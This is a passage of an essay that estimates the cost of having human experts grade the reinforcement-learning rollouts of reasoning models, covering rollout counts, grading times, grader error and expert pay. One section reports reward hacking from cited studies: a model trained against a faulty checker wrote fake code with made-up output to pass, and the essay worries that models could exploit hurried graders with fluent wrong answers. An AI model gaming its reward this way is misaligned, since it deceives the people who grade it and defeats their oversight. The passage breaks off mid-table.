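The developers' goals explain more of the difference. Both runs near 100,000 rollouts began with an already capable model. Li and colleagues started from one that its developer had tuned to follow instructions, and the count includes only the rollouts before the model reached a set score. Chi and colleagues improved their model's win rate against its starting version by 6.7 percentage points, counting only websites that worked. Yu and colleagues took a raw base model from almost zero to 50 percent on the 2024 AIME. So 100,000 rollouts is a reasonable figure for improving a good model at one kind of task, but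 not for teaching a base model to reason.

The number of rollouts also depends on the training recipe. Hu and colleagues started from the same base model as Yu and colleagues, and both teams beat DeepSeek's result on the 2024 AIME, but one run used 9.8 million rollouts and the other kept 2.6 million. The first number is nearly four times the second, or about twice as large if the second run threw away half of its groups and those rollouts are counted too.

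The total also depends on when the developer decides to stop. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's pass rate on held-out questions, in which the share of the eventual improvement reached after C GPU-hours is

share = 1 / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

Here M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. For the largest run, M was 10,909 and B was 1.70, so the model had reached the halfway point after 11 percent of the run. By the formula, it had made 93 percent of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent at 100,000.

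If the rollouts came at a steady rate, the first half of the improvement took about 1.7 million rollouts, and the last 7.6 million added only 5 percent of the possible gain. The first half probably took somewhat more than that, because early answers tend to be shorter and quicker to generate. A developer with a free verifier has little reason to stop early, but one paying experts would probably give up that last 5 percent and might need only a few million rollouts for a run of this kind.

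Cutting the number of answers per question would reduce grading, but it may also worsen the results. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes experiments with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, in which larger groups gave better test results for a similar training time, though on more GPUs. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while holding the total batch fixed, and found little difference. Together with Li and colleagues' comparison, this suggests that smaller groups do little harm if the developer adds enough questions to keep the total number of answers the same, but then the number of scores doesn't fall.

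### Whole projects, and runs nobody outside can count

All these totals describe single runs. Wang and colleagues at Amazon report 30 results in their main comparison, 16 with GRPO and 14 with the *DAPO* recipe. If every run followed the standard settings, the comparison used

16 × 8.192 million + 14 × 4.096 million ≈ 188 million rollouts

This is 23 times the total for one GRPO run, and it leaves out the experiments with other model sizes and repeated random seeds. A developer who only wanted a trained model would skip most of these comparisons, because they were meant to show that the method works.

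Khatri and colleagues' project is closer to what a developer would have to do, because they were searching for settings that would hold up in a long run. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the largest run. At that run's rate of 24 GPU-seconds per rollout, the whole project would have produced about 61 million rollouts. The real number may be higher, since the shorter trials seem to have generated answers faster. The estimated total is at least four times that of the largest run, which agrees with the range of 4 to 10 that Denain and Wu's spending estimates implied.

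The frontier laboratories don't publish rollout counts for their models. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but they cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the laboratories have replaced them several times since.

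The number of rollouts can't be calculated from compute alone. R1-Zero and the largest ScaleRL run each took about 100,000 GPU-hours, on different chips and with models of very different sizes, but R1-Zero produced 5.3 million rollouts and the ScaleRL run produced 15.2 million. Ten times the compute could mean ten times as many answers, or the same number of answers from a larger model that reasons for longer. Any estimate of what it would cost to grade a current frontier run by hand therefore has to assume a number of rollouts.

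## Estimating the minutes an expert judgment takes

In a run the size of R1-Zero's, every extra minute per judgment adds almost 89,000 hours of expert time. The time per judgment depends mostly on what the expert has to check.

| What the expert does | Plausible minutes per answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a final answer against a known one | under 1 | Assumption |
| Applies a rubric | 5 for a short answer, up to 120 for a research proposal | Reported times and researchers' estimates |
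| Compares two outputs | 22 to 55 (45 to 110 per pair) | Allotted and recorded times |
| Verifies a whole argument | 10 to 60 | Reading speed and assumptions |

The fastest check is comparing a response with an answer key, and a program can usually do that without an expert. When there is no key, the expert must already know the answer or work it out, and working it out can take longer than reading the response.

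### How long it takes to read an answer

An expert has to read an argument to verify it, so a judgment takes at least as long as the reading. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300.

DeepSeek's main fine-tuning examples average 5,355 tokens. At about 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is roughly 4,000 words:

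4,000 / 238 ≈ 17 minutes

Most adults would take 13 to 23 minutes to read one such answer. Reading a group of 16 would take an expert about four and a half hours, not counting the time needed to judge whether the answers are right.

For technical material, 17 minutes is probably too low. The reading rates come from ordinary prose, and a line of algebra takes longer than its word count suggests. Brysbaert describes the reading researcher Carver's older theory that people slow to 200 words a minute to learn a text and 138 to memorise it, which would give 20 and 29 minutes. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds, except between reading and scanning, but a grader who rereads a doubtful step will need extra time.

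Some answers are also far longer than the average. An R1-Zero answer that reached the original limit of 32,768 tokens would take an hour and 43 minutes to read at the same rate, and one that reached the later, doubled limit would take almost three and a half hours. The 5,355-token average comes from examples that DeepSeek had already selected, partly for readability, so the average for raw rollouts may differ.

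An expert could save most of this time by skipping the reasoning and reading only the final summary, which takes about two minutes if it is 500 words long. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model for helpfulness that likewise scored only the final summary, though the reward model for safety covered the reasoning too.

This shortcut accepts answers that are right for the wrong reasons. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the full solutions that AI models gave to competition problems with known final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30 percent. Only 59.5 percent of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The two models had similar scores on final answers, so a grader who checked only those would have missed the difference.

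### What studies of human graders report

The best measurement comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected realistic work tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts in each occupation to rank unlabelled deliverables, some by AI models and some by human professionals. For a subset of 220 tasks, monitoring software recorded how long grading took. Experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task.

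Each session covered at least two deliverables and a written justification, so the time per deliverable was at most about 55 minutes. It also included reading the request and any reference files, which about two thirds of the tasks had. In reinforcement learning an expert could do that preparation once for a whole group:

minutes per rollout = preparation / rollouts in the group + minutes to judge one answer

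Suppose 30 of the 109 minutes went to preparation, leaving 39.5 minutes to grade each of the two deliverables. With a group of 16, the average time per deliverable would fall from 55 minutes to about 41, and one expert would still need 11 hours to grade the group.

The research-plan evaluation by Goel and colleagues gives a lower figure of 22.5 minutes per plan, but that is the time they allotted rather than a measurement.

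Rubrics can make short answers much quicker to grade. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared AI graders with small groups of people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6 in about five hours, or 6.4 minutes per essay. Three research assistants each marked 48 answers about biology in about four hours, or 5 minutes per answer, using checklists of 1 to 22 items. The study had asked the administrative assistants to finish in three to five hours and the research assistants in four to six, so the results partly reflect those targets. A specialist might be faster, or might notice more problems and take longer.

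Longer documents take much more time, even with a rubric. *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of students' research proposals and the feedback on them, gives rough estimates of grading time. Grading one proposal by set criteria typically took one to two hours, and grading one student's review of a proposal took 20 to 40 minutes. Writing a full review with comments and scores took two to four hours early in the semester and one to two hours once the graders had more experience. If experts on a training run sped up similarly, a short pilot would overestimate grading times by a factor of about two.

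Dekoninck and colleagues don't give the minutes per proof, but their schedule sets a rough ceiling. Thirteen judges, all former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants or people who had reached the last stages of national selection, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. About 10 percent of the proofs had two judges, which makes roughly 5,570 judgments. If all thirteen had worked 40 hours a week, they would have spent

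13 × 4 × 40 × 60 / 5,570 ≈ 22 minutes per proof

The judges probably worked fewer hours than that, so the real figure was probably lower. They often had reference solutions, and for most of the project an AI model listed possible errors for them to look at. They could also decline proofs that were too convoluted, which an expert grading every rollout in a training run couldn't do without leaving gaps in the groups.

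None of these grading times includes creating the task. Experts reported that the GDPval tasks took 404 minutes on average to do from scratch, almost four times as long as the first grading session. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate machine-learning research, writing a single rubric and its notes took "many tens of hours". If a rubric took 40 hours to write and was used for 25.6 rollouts, the lower of the plausible averages for R1-Zero, it would add 94 minutes to each. A detailed rubric therefore saves expert time only if the model attempts each question many times, or if something cheaper than an expert applies the rubric.

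### How often experts agree

Two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict on a proof 90.4 percent of the time. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 0.05, or one wrong verdict in 20. The true rate could be higher, because most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and both judges might miss a well-hidden error.

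Patwardhan and colleagues' graders agreed 71 percent of the time, which would give an error rate of 18 percent by the same formula. But the graders were stating preferences between pieces of professional work, so some of the disagreement was presumably a matter of taste rather than error.

A developer could get more reliable scores by having three experts grade every rollout and taking the majority verdict. If each expert errs independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This cuts a 5 percent error rate to 0.7 percent and an 18 percent rate to about 8 percent. It also triples the time, so a 20-minute judgment becomes an hour and the gap grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude. Using two experts, and a third only when they disagree, gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.1 judgments per rollout if two experts agree 90.4 percent of the time, or 2.3 if they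 agree 71 percent of the time.

Some disagreement between graders does no harm in GRPO. Each advantage is relative to the group, so a harsh grader and a generous one produce the same advantages if their marks differ only in level or spread. In the earlier example, a lawyer who halved all four marks would not have changed the advantages. This holds only if the same person grades the whole group. If two lawyers split the group, the difference in their standards looks like a difference in the answers.

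### How much grading error training can tolerate

If training can tolerate some wrong scores, experts may be able to work faster. The argument for tolerance is simple when the errors are random. Suppose a grader reverses each pass/fail verdict with probability ε. The expected score is then

expected score = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true score

If the grader's error rate ε is 10 percent, a correct answer scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference shrinks by a fifth, but the correct answer still scores higher on average. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) makes this argument for GRPO, and adds that errors average out over the many groups in a run. Random errors do much more damage when the scores are used to pick the best of 32 answers, since a wrong answer mistakenly graded as correct can be the one picked.

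Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores it receives, so equal expected scores don't guarantee equal expected advantages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted some of the test results. When they reversed every result for a whole group at once, average scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. Performance fell substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are fairly uncertain, and the data at 20 percent are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

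An expert who misjudges one answer in a group of 16 does more harm than one who misjudges the whole group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual rollouts at a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training and 0.891 for whole-group errors at the same rate. The untrained model scored 0.487, so the run with individual errors achieved 91 percent of the clean run's improvement. That figure rests on only two runs.

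Results for higher error rates vary widely between models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with reversed scores on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent after clean training. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. In *VIMPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, reversing 25 percent of rewards hurt both methods. If the errors are random, an error rate of 5 percent looks safe. A rate of 18 percent would probably work with some loss of performance, and rates above 30 percent would be risky.

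Gupta and Joshi summarise a grader's random errors in one number, J. If a grader passes a share a of the bad answers and fails a share b of the good ones, then

J = 1 − a − b

and the average training signal shrinks by a factor of J. The scatter in pass/fail scores stays about the same, so by a standard statistical rule of thumb a run needs about 1/J² times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal. This lets us compare extra graders with extra rollouts. The table shows how many judgments would be worth 100 perfect ones.

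| Graders per rollout | If experts agree 90.4% of the time | If experts agree 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 124 | 238 |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 216 | 328 |
| Three | 309 | 429 |

Using one grader per rollout costs the least in both columns. An extra rollout cost DeepSeek only about 4 cents in computing, so an expert with another 20 minutes should normally grade a new rollout rather than one a colleague has already graded.

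The same rule can show when hurrying saves expert time. Suppose a careful 20-minute reading produces 5 percent errors in each direction and a 5-minute skim produces 20 percent. The careful reader has a J of 0.9 and needs 20/0.81, or about 25 minutes, to provide as much signal as one perfect judgment. The skimmer has a J of 0.6 and needs only about 14 minutes. On these assumptions, skimming takes less time for the same signal until its error rate reaches about 27 percent. But the rule leaves out any permanent loss in final performance, and it applies only if a hurried expert's mistakes are random.

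The second assumption is weaker. A hurried expert is more likely to accept an answer that is fluent, well laid out and wrong in a way that takes effort to spot. This error is systematic because it depends on features of the answer, which a model can learn to produce.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much this matters. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added faults to the checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, as did a rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format, since the model learned to avoid that format. Faults that accepted wrong answers were more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and the model stopped improving before it reached its full potential. When the checker accepted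 anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's success rate was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training without the fault.

This was hard to predict from the initial error rate. Very few answers contained the trigger at first, so a test of the checker before training would have shown almost no errors. Likewise, 95 percent agreement between experts in a pilot study would not be reassuring if the remaining 5 percent were all errors of the same kind.

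Unlike a fixed program, an expert would presumably notice if every answer started to contain fake code, and could stop rewarding it. Subtle flaws are a greater worry. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models openly admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, so graders mostly had to find the errors themselves. Presentation can also affect expert verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders considered style and formatting as well as correctness, and the model with the best overall results stood out for its appearance, while a different model stood out for accuracy. None of these studies trained a model on live expert grades, so we don't know how quickly a model would learn to exploit a tired expert.

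*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that reward can rise during a run while correctness falls, and that the information available in ordinary training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Extra feedback from audits can reduce these errors. If experts skimmed every answer for 5 minutes and spent a full hour checking a random 5 percent, the average would rise to only 8 minutes. Telling graders to fail an answer when in doubt would also help, because in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them, even when J was the same.

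### Low, middle and high estimates

These estimates are for one grader per rollout, and exclude recruitment, training and writing rubrics.

| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer of about 500 words, marked with an existing rubric | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Argument of about 4,000 words, checked throughout | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Research plan or professional deliverable | 20 minutes | 55 minutes | 120 minutes |

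For the short answer, the low figure is reading time alone, the middle figure comes from RAND's biology graders, and the high figure doubles the middle one to allow for a specialist who looks things up.

The estimates for the long argument are the least certain because they are based mainly on reading speed. An expert could finish in ten minutes only by reading fast and stopping at the first fatal error. Twenty minutes allows one reading with a few pauses, and is close to the maximum for the competition proofs. An hour allows two slow readings and 15 minutes to check doubtful steps.

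For plans and deliverables, the low figure is close to Goel and colleagues' allowance, the middle figure is half the length of OpenAI's recorded session, and the high figure is the upper estimate for grading a student's research proposal. The base case of 10 minutes is therefore ample for a short answer, tight for a long argument, and at most half of what a professional deliverable would need.

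## Estimating what an expert hour costs and how many can be bought

The base case assumes that an expert charges $100 an hour. Specialists who grade AI output in the United States earn roughly that on average, but a developer who hires them through an agency pays about $150. When the developer also pays for time spent on training, checking and waiting, an hour of usable grading costs about $200, twice the base case.

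### What the experts earn

Much of this work goes through agencies that hire professionals as contractors and sell their work to AI developers. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Mercor, one of the biggest, claimed on its website that its average pay was $86 an hour. A later Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, gives averages of $111 from the website and about $125 from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Part of the increase may come from hiring more doctors and lawyers rather than paying more for the same work.

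The table below compares ordinary American wages with advertised pay for AI work. The wages are May 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the agencies' job boards, supplies the median rate each agency advertised on December 4, 2026. The last column combines Mercor's ranges from Dagens PS with rates from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, and a Mercor listing quoted by gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*

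| Profession | Mean US wage per hour | Agency medians per hour | Other advertised rates per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $133 | $37 to $180, including nurses | $110 to $250 |
| Lawyers | $89 | $20 to $141 | $60 to $150; up to $400 for civil rights lawyers |
| Scientists | $82 (physicists) | $90 overall, $114 at the top agency | $60 to $80 for biology PhDs; $170 in condensed matter physics |
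| Mathematicians | $62 | as for scientists | no separate rate |
| Programmers | $71 | $30 to $110 | up to $120 |

The better agencies pay more than an ordinary job in the same profession, but pay depends more on the agency than on the profession. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour, 12.5 times Volga Partners' median of $24. The two presumably hire different people, since few experienced American doctors would work for $24 an hour. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to how much work is available.

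Research papers that state what they paid tend to report much lower pay. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, paid legal experts 40,000 won an hour, about $30. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians with at least five years of practice $4 for each comparison of two answers, which took about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour. *LexRubric* (2026) paid legal experts between $44.10 and $73.50 per question for a model answer and a list of scoring criteria, but does not give the hours needed to calculate an hourly wage.

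A developer could therefore cut the bill to a third or less by hiring where wages are lower. This works for mathematics, which is the same everywhere, but less well for law, because a lawyer in Seoul is unlikely to know whether an answer about a New Hampshire wiretapping indictment is right.

### From an expert's pay to a developer's bill

The agency's share comes on top of the expert's pay. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays financial documents seen by The Information, Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. An expert who earns $100 therefore costs the customer

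100 / (2/3) = $150

Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives similar proportions for a competitor, Micro1, which takes in $500 million a year and keeps $150 to $200 million as net revenue. (The article says Micro1 keeps 60 to 70 percent of the total, but the figures only add up if it pays out that share.) The markup may grow. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 percent by 2030, though some of that increase would come from changes in what it sells.

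In return, the agency finds and screens the experts. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, or one hire per 50 to 100 applications. If a $100-an-hour professional interviewed every applicant for 15 minutes, interviews would cost $1,250 to $2,500 per hire. Mercor uses an AI interviewer instead. It also pays a $250 referral bonus, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The bonus adds $12.50 an hour if the expert works 20 hours, but only $1.25 an hour if they work 200, so recruitment is expensive mainly when experts leave quickly.

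The developer also pays for hours that produce no new scores, because experts need to learn the marking scheme and someone has to check their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about contractors who train AI, describes a writer, Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred people. They wrote questions, ideal answers and scoring criteria, which other workers then reviewed. Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

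Katya bore the cost of that idle time. A developer running reinforcement learning probably couldn't push the whole cost onto the experts, because the same trained graders have to be available whenever a new batch of answers arrives. Suppose that for every 100 hours of grading, experts spend another 10 hours in training, 10 regrading a sample of each other's work and 15 on paid standby. The developer then pays for 135 hours:

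135 × $150 / 100 ≈ $200 per hour of grading

The 35 extra hours are an assumption, but doubling all three would raise the price only to $255 and the gap by only 0.1. The expert's own rate matters more. By the same method, a $30-an-hour expert costs about $60 and a $200-an-hour doctor about $400.

Some customers save money by allowing less time per task. Bianet describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time limit and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This lowers the nominal price per judgment, but it also encourages graders to read hurriedly and accept wrong answers that are fluently written.

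### What four budgets buy

The table shows how many hours and judgments each reference budget covers, at 10 minutes per judgment.

| Budget | Hours at $100 | Judgments at $100 an hour | Hours at $200 | Judgments at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 million | 100,000 | 600,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
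| $100 million | 1 million | 6 million | 500,000 | 3 million |

A university or hospital research group might have a budget of $100,000. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted sets of scoring criteria for medical AI. At the study's rate of $100 an hour, their time comes to $91,900, nearly the group's whole budget.

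A budget of $1 million suits a well-funded start-up, or one project inside a large company. It is more than three times what DeepSeek spent on computing for R1-Zero and R1 together. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench is probably near this size. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues. That work has no stated price, but at the rates in *LexRubric*, with one expert per dialogue, the experts would earn $220,000 to $370,000 in total. Two experts per dialogue, hired through an agency, would cost $660,000 to $1.1 million.

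A developer with $10 million could have paid for the human feedback used to train an earlier generation of chatbots. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected more than a million comparisons, in which a labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked the better one. Lambert estimates that a piece of preference data costs roughly $1 to $10, which would put the total between $1 million and $10 million. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts are only about five times as many as a million comparisons.

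But Meta screened those labellers for how well they could read, write and follow its guidelines, and didn't require professional expertise. They mostly judged whether a chat answer was helpful or safe, which a careful layperson can do. According to Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, when laboratories began to build models for mathematics and science, they started hiring doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates at $50 to $100 an hour. A million ten-minute judgments at the full price of $200 an hour would cost $33 million. The specialist projects above produced thousands or tens of thousands of items, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written criteria prohibitive.

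Few organisations outside the AI laboratories spend $10 million on this kind of work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models). Its other customers together spent about $55 million, so a single customer spending $10 million would have accounted for nearly a fifth of that amount.

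The leading laboratories can afford $100 million. They accounted for about $559 million of Mercor's revenue in six months. If ten laboratories had split that equally, each would have been spending $112 million a year with Mercor alone, and the largest customers presumably spent far more. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI's internal forecasts put its spending on training data at $500 million in a single year, falling to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. That may include licences for books and news as well as human grading. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). A $100 million grading bill would have been about half a percent of that.

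But these annual budgets cover every kind of data a laboratory buys, for all of its models. Spending $100 million on grades for one training run would be a much bigger commitment than it appears next to those totals.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

The best-known comparison of labelling and computing costs is Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. They also added up the reported computing cost of training leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

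I would not read this as the ratio for any particular model.

The revenue covers a year of work for all the companies' customers, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of a few models. Zhu and Kang say they exclude the cost of building data centres and the research that came before each final run. Much of the labelling was also used in that earlier research, so the revenue includes spending on experiments that the computing figure leaves out.

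Denain and Wu estimated that final runs make up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of research computing. If that range applied to the final runs in Zhu and Kang's total, the ratio of labelling to research computing would fall from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

More recent figures also suggest that computing costs more than human data. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an article in Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $12 billion a year. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that laboratories together spend over $10 billion a year on data, most of it from about five companies. One laboratory's research computing may therefore cost as much as the whole industry's human data.

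Even the $10 billion is hard to confirm. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, The Information puts Handshake's at nearly $1 billion, and Dagens PS reports more than $1 billion for Surge AI. With Micro1's $500 million, the total is about $4.5 billion. Scale AI and smaller companies would add to it. But Micro1 can sell the same data to several customers, so total revenue doesn't show how much new human work customers bought.

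Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor. The factor of 88 can't describe the industry's total spending. Mercor had only about $10 million in revenue two years before its 2026 fundraising, according to The Information, while Scale AI had about $870 million in 2024. The Information also reported that Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in one half-year, apparently in 2024, so Scale must have sold about $100 million in the same half of 2023. An 88-fold increase from that amount alone would have brought the industry's total to at least $8.8 billion in 2024. Perhaps the 88 is an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which can be skewed by rapid growth at one very small company.

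Their two case studies come closer to the cost of a single run, because they start from the number of training samples:

| Model | Samples | Data cost at $100 each | Computing cost | Ratio | Price per sample at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

MiniMax-M1 is a general reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL turns ordinary questions into database queries. The $100 price for a human-made sample is assumed, and neither developer reported paying it. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 a sample, data would cost about 3 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and about 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

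A price of $100 is reasonable for writing a question and its answer key. After an agency's markup, the pay in *LexRubric* comes to $66 to $110 per question, and the clinicians' $29.50 per set of criteria comes to $44. But $100 is high for grading one answer, which costs $16.67 in the base case and $33 at the full hourly price. A sample here is a question, which the model attempts many times during training. The $14 million would cover writing MiniMax-M1's questions and answer keys once, but not having an expert read any of the attempts.

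### How many specialists there are

In the large professions, money is a tighter limit than the supply of experts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 755,000 employed physicians in the United States, about the same number of lawyers, and 1.7 million software developers. If a tenth of the physicians each graded answers for 5 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, they would supply 18 million hours, but the $100 million budget would buy at most 1 million.

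In narrow fields, the number of experts can limit how many hours a developer can buy. The same survey counts 1,190 pediatric surgeons, who earn an average of $241 an hour. It leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated practices, so the true number is somewhat higher. If a tenth of those 1,190 worked 5 hours a week at their usual rate, they would supply about 28,600 hours a year and cost the developer about $10 million, including the agency's share. To spend $100 million on American pediatric surgeons, a developer would have to persuade many more of them to take part.

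The official count understates the number of research mathematicians. The survey lists only 2,030 people as mathematicians because it classes most academics as teachers. Another 47,670 people teach mathematical sciences at colleges and universities. If a fifth of them do research, the total is about 11,600. If a twentieth of those can judge a new proof in a given specialty, that leaves about 580 people. With the same tenth working the same hours, they would supply about 13,900 hours a year, which would cost only $1.9 million at $90 an hour plus the agency's share.

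Both estimates cover one country, and the shares are guesses. Recruiting worldwide might multiply the numbers several times, and higher pay would attract more people. But a surgeon's spare hours are limited at any price, and Foody already puts demand from laboratories at three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. (A company that sells experts' time has some interest in making it sound scarce.)

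The size of an agency's network is a poor guide to how much grading it can deliver. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, while 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor in a given week. Dagens PS reports daily payments of over $4 million, which at $111 an hour would cover about 252,000 hours a week. That averages a believable 8.4 hours for each of the 30,000 people working that week, but only three minutes for each of the five million in the network.

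## The gap in orders of magnitude

In the base case, where one expert spends 10 minutes on each answer and charges $100 an hour, grading every rollout of R1-Zero would cost $89 million. This is nearly three orders of magnitude more than a university group's $100,000 budget and slightly less than the $100 million a leading laboratory might set aside. Using inputs that better match the evidence, the cost is still $89 million for short answers, but it rises to $355 million for long arguments and almost $1 billion for professional deliverables.

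### The base case

R1-Zero's rollouts would take

5,324,800 × 10/60 = 887,467 hours

or 444 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The table repeats the calculation for a run of 100,000 rollouts, close to the smallest in the published record, and for one of 15 million, close to Khatri and colleagues' largest.

| Rollouts | Working years | Bill | Gap at $100,000 | Gap at $1 million | Gap at $10 million | Gap at $100 million |
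|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 | $1.7 million | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 5,324,800 (R1-Zero) | 444 | $89 million | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 15 million | 1,250 | $250 million | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step, so $1 million would pay for grading about 117 of its 10,400 steps, and $10 million about 1,170. A start-up with $1 million could grade more than half of a 100,000-rollout run, which might be enough to improve an already capable model at one kind of task.

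Each dollar spent on grading also buys less improvement late in a long run. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, grading would cost $28 million for the first half of the improvement and $126 million for the 5 percent gained in the second half of the run.

### A low case, a high case and better inputs

Suppose an expert needs only 1 minute per answer and charges $50 an hour. R1-Zero's bill falls to

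5,324,800 × 1/60 × $50 = $4.4 million

Now suppose that three experts grade each answer, each takes an hour, and each charges $200:

5,324,800 × 3 × 1 × $200 = $3.2 billion

The second bill is 720 times the first, a difference of 2.9 orders of magnitude. The time per judgment differs by a factor of 60, which accounts for 1.8 of those orders, or over 60 percent. The hourly rate adds 0.6 and the number of graders adds 0.5.

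Some assumptions in both cases are too extreme. One minute is only enough time to compare an answer with a key, and paying three graders per rollout is a poor use of money. The full hourly prices calculated earlier are about $60 where wages are low, $200 for American specialists and $400 for the better-paid doctors.

The next table combines those three prices with the low, middle and high grading times for each kind of work. It assumes one grader per rollout and as many rollouts as there were in R1-Zero's training.

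| Work to be graded | Minutes | Low bill | Middle bill | High bill | Middle gap at $1 million | Middle gap at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
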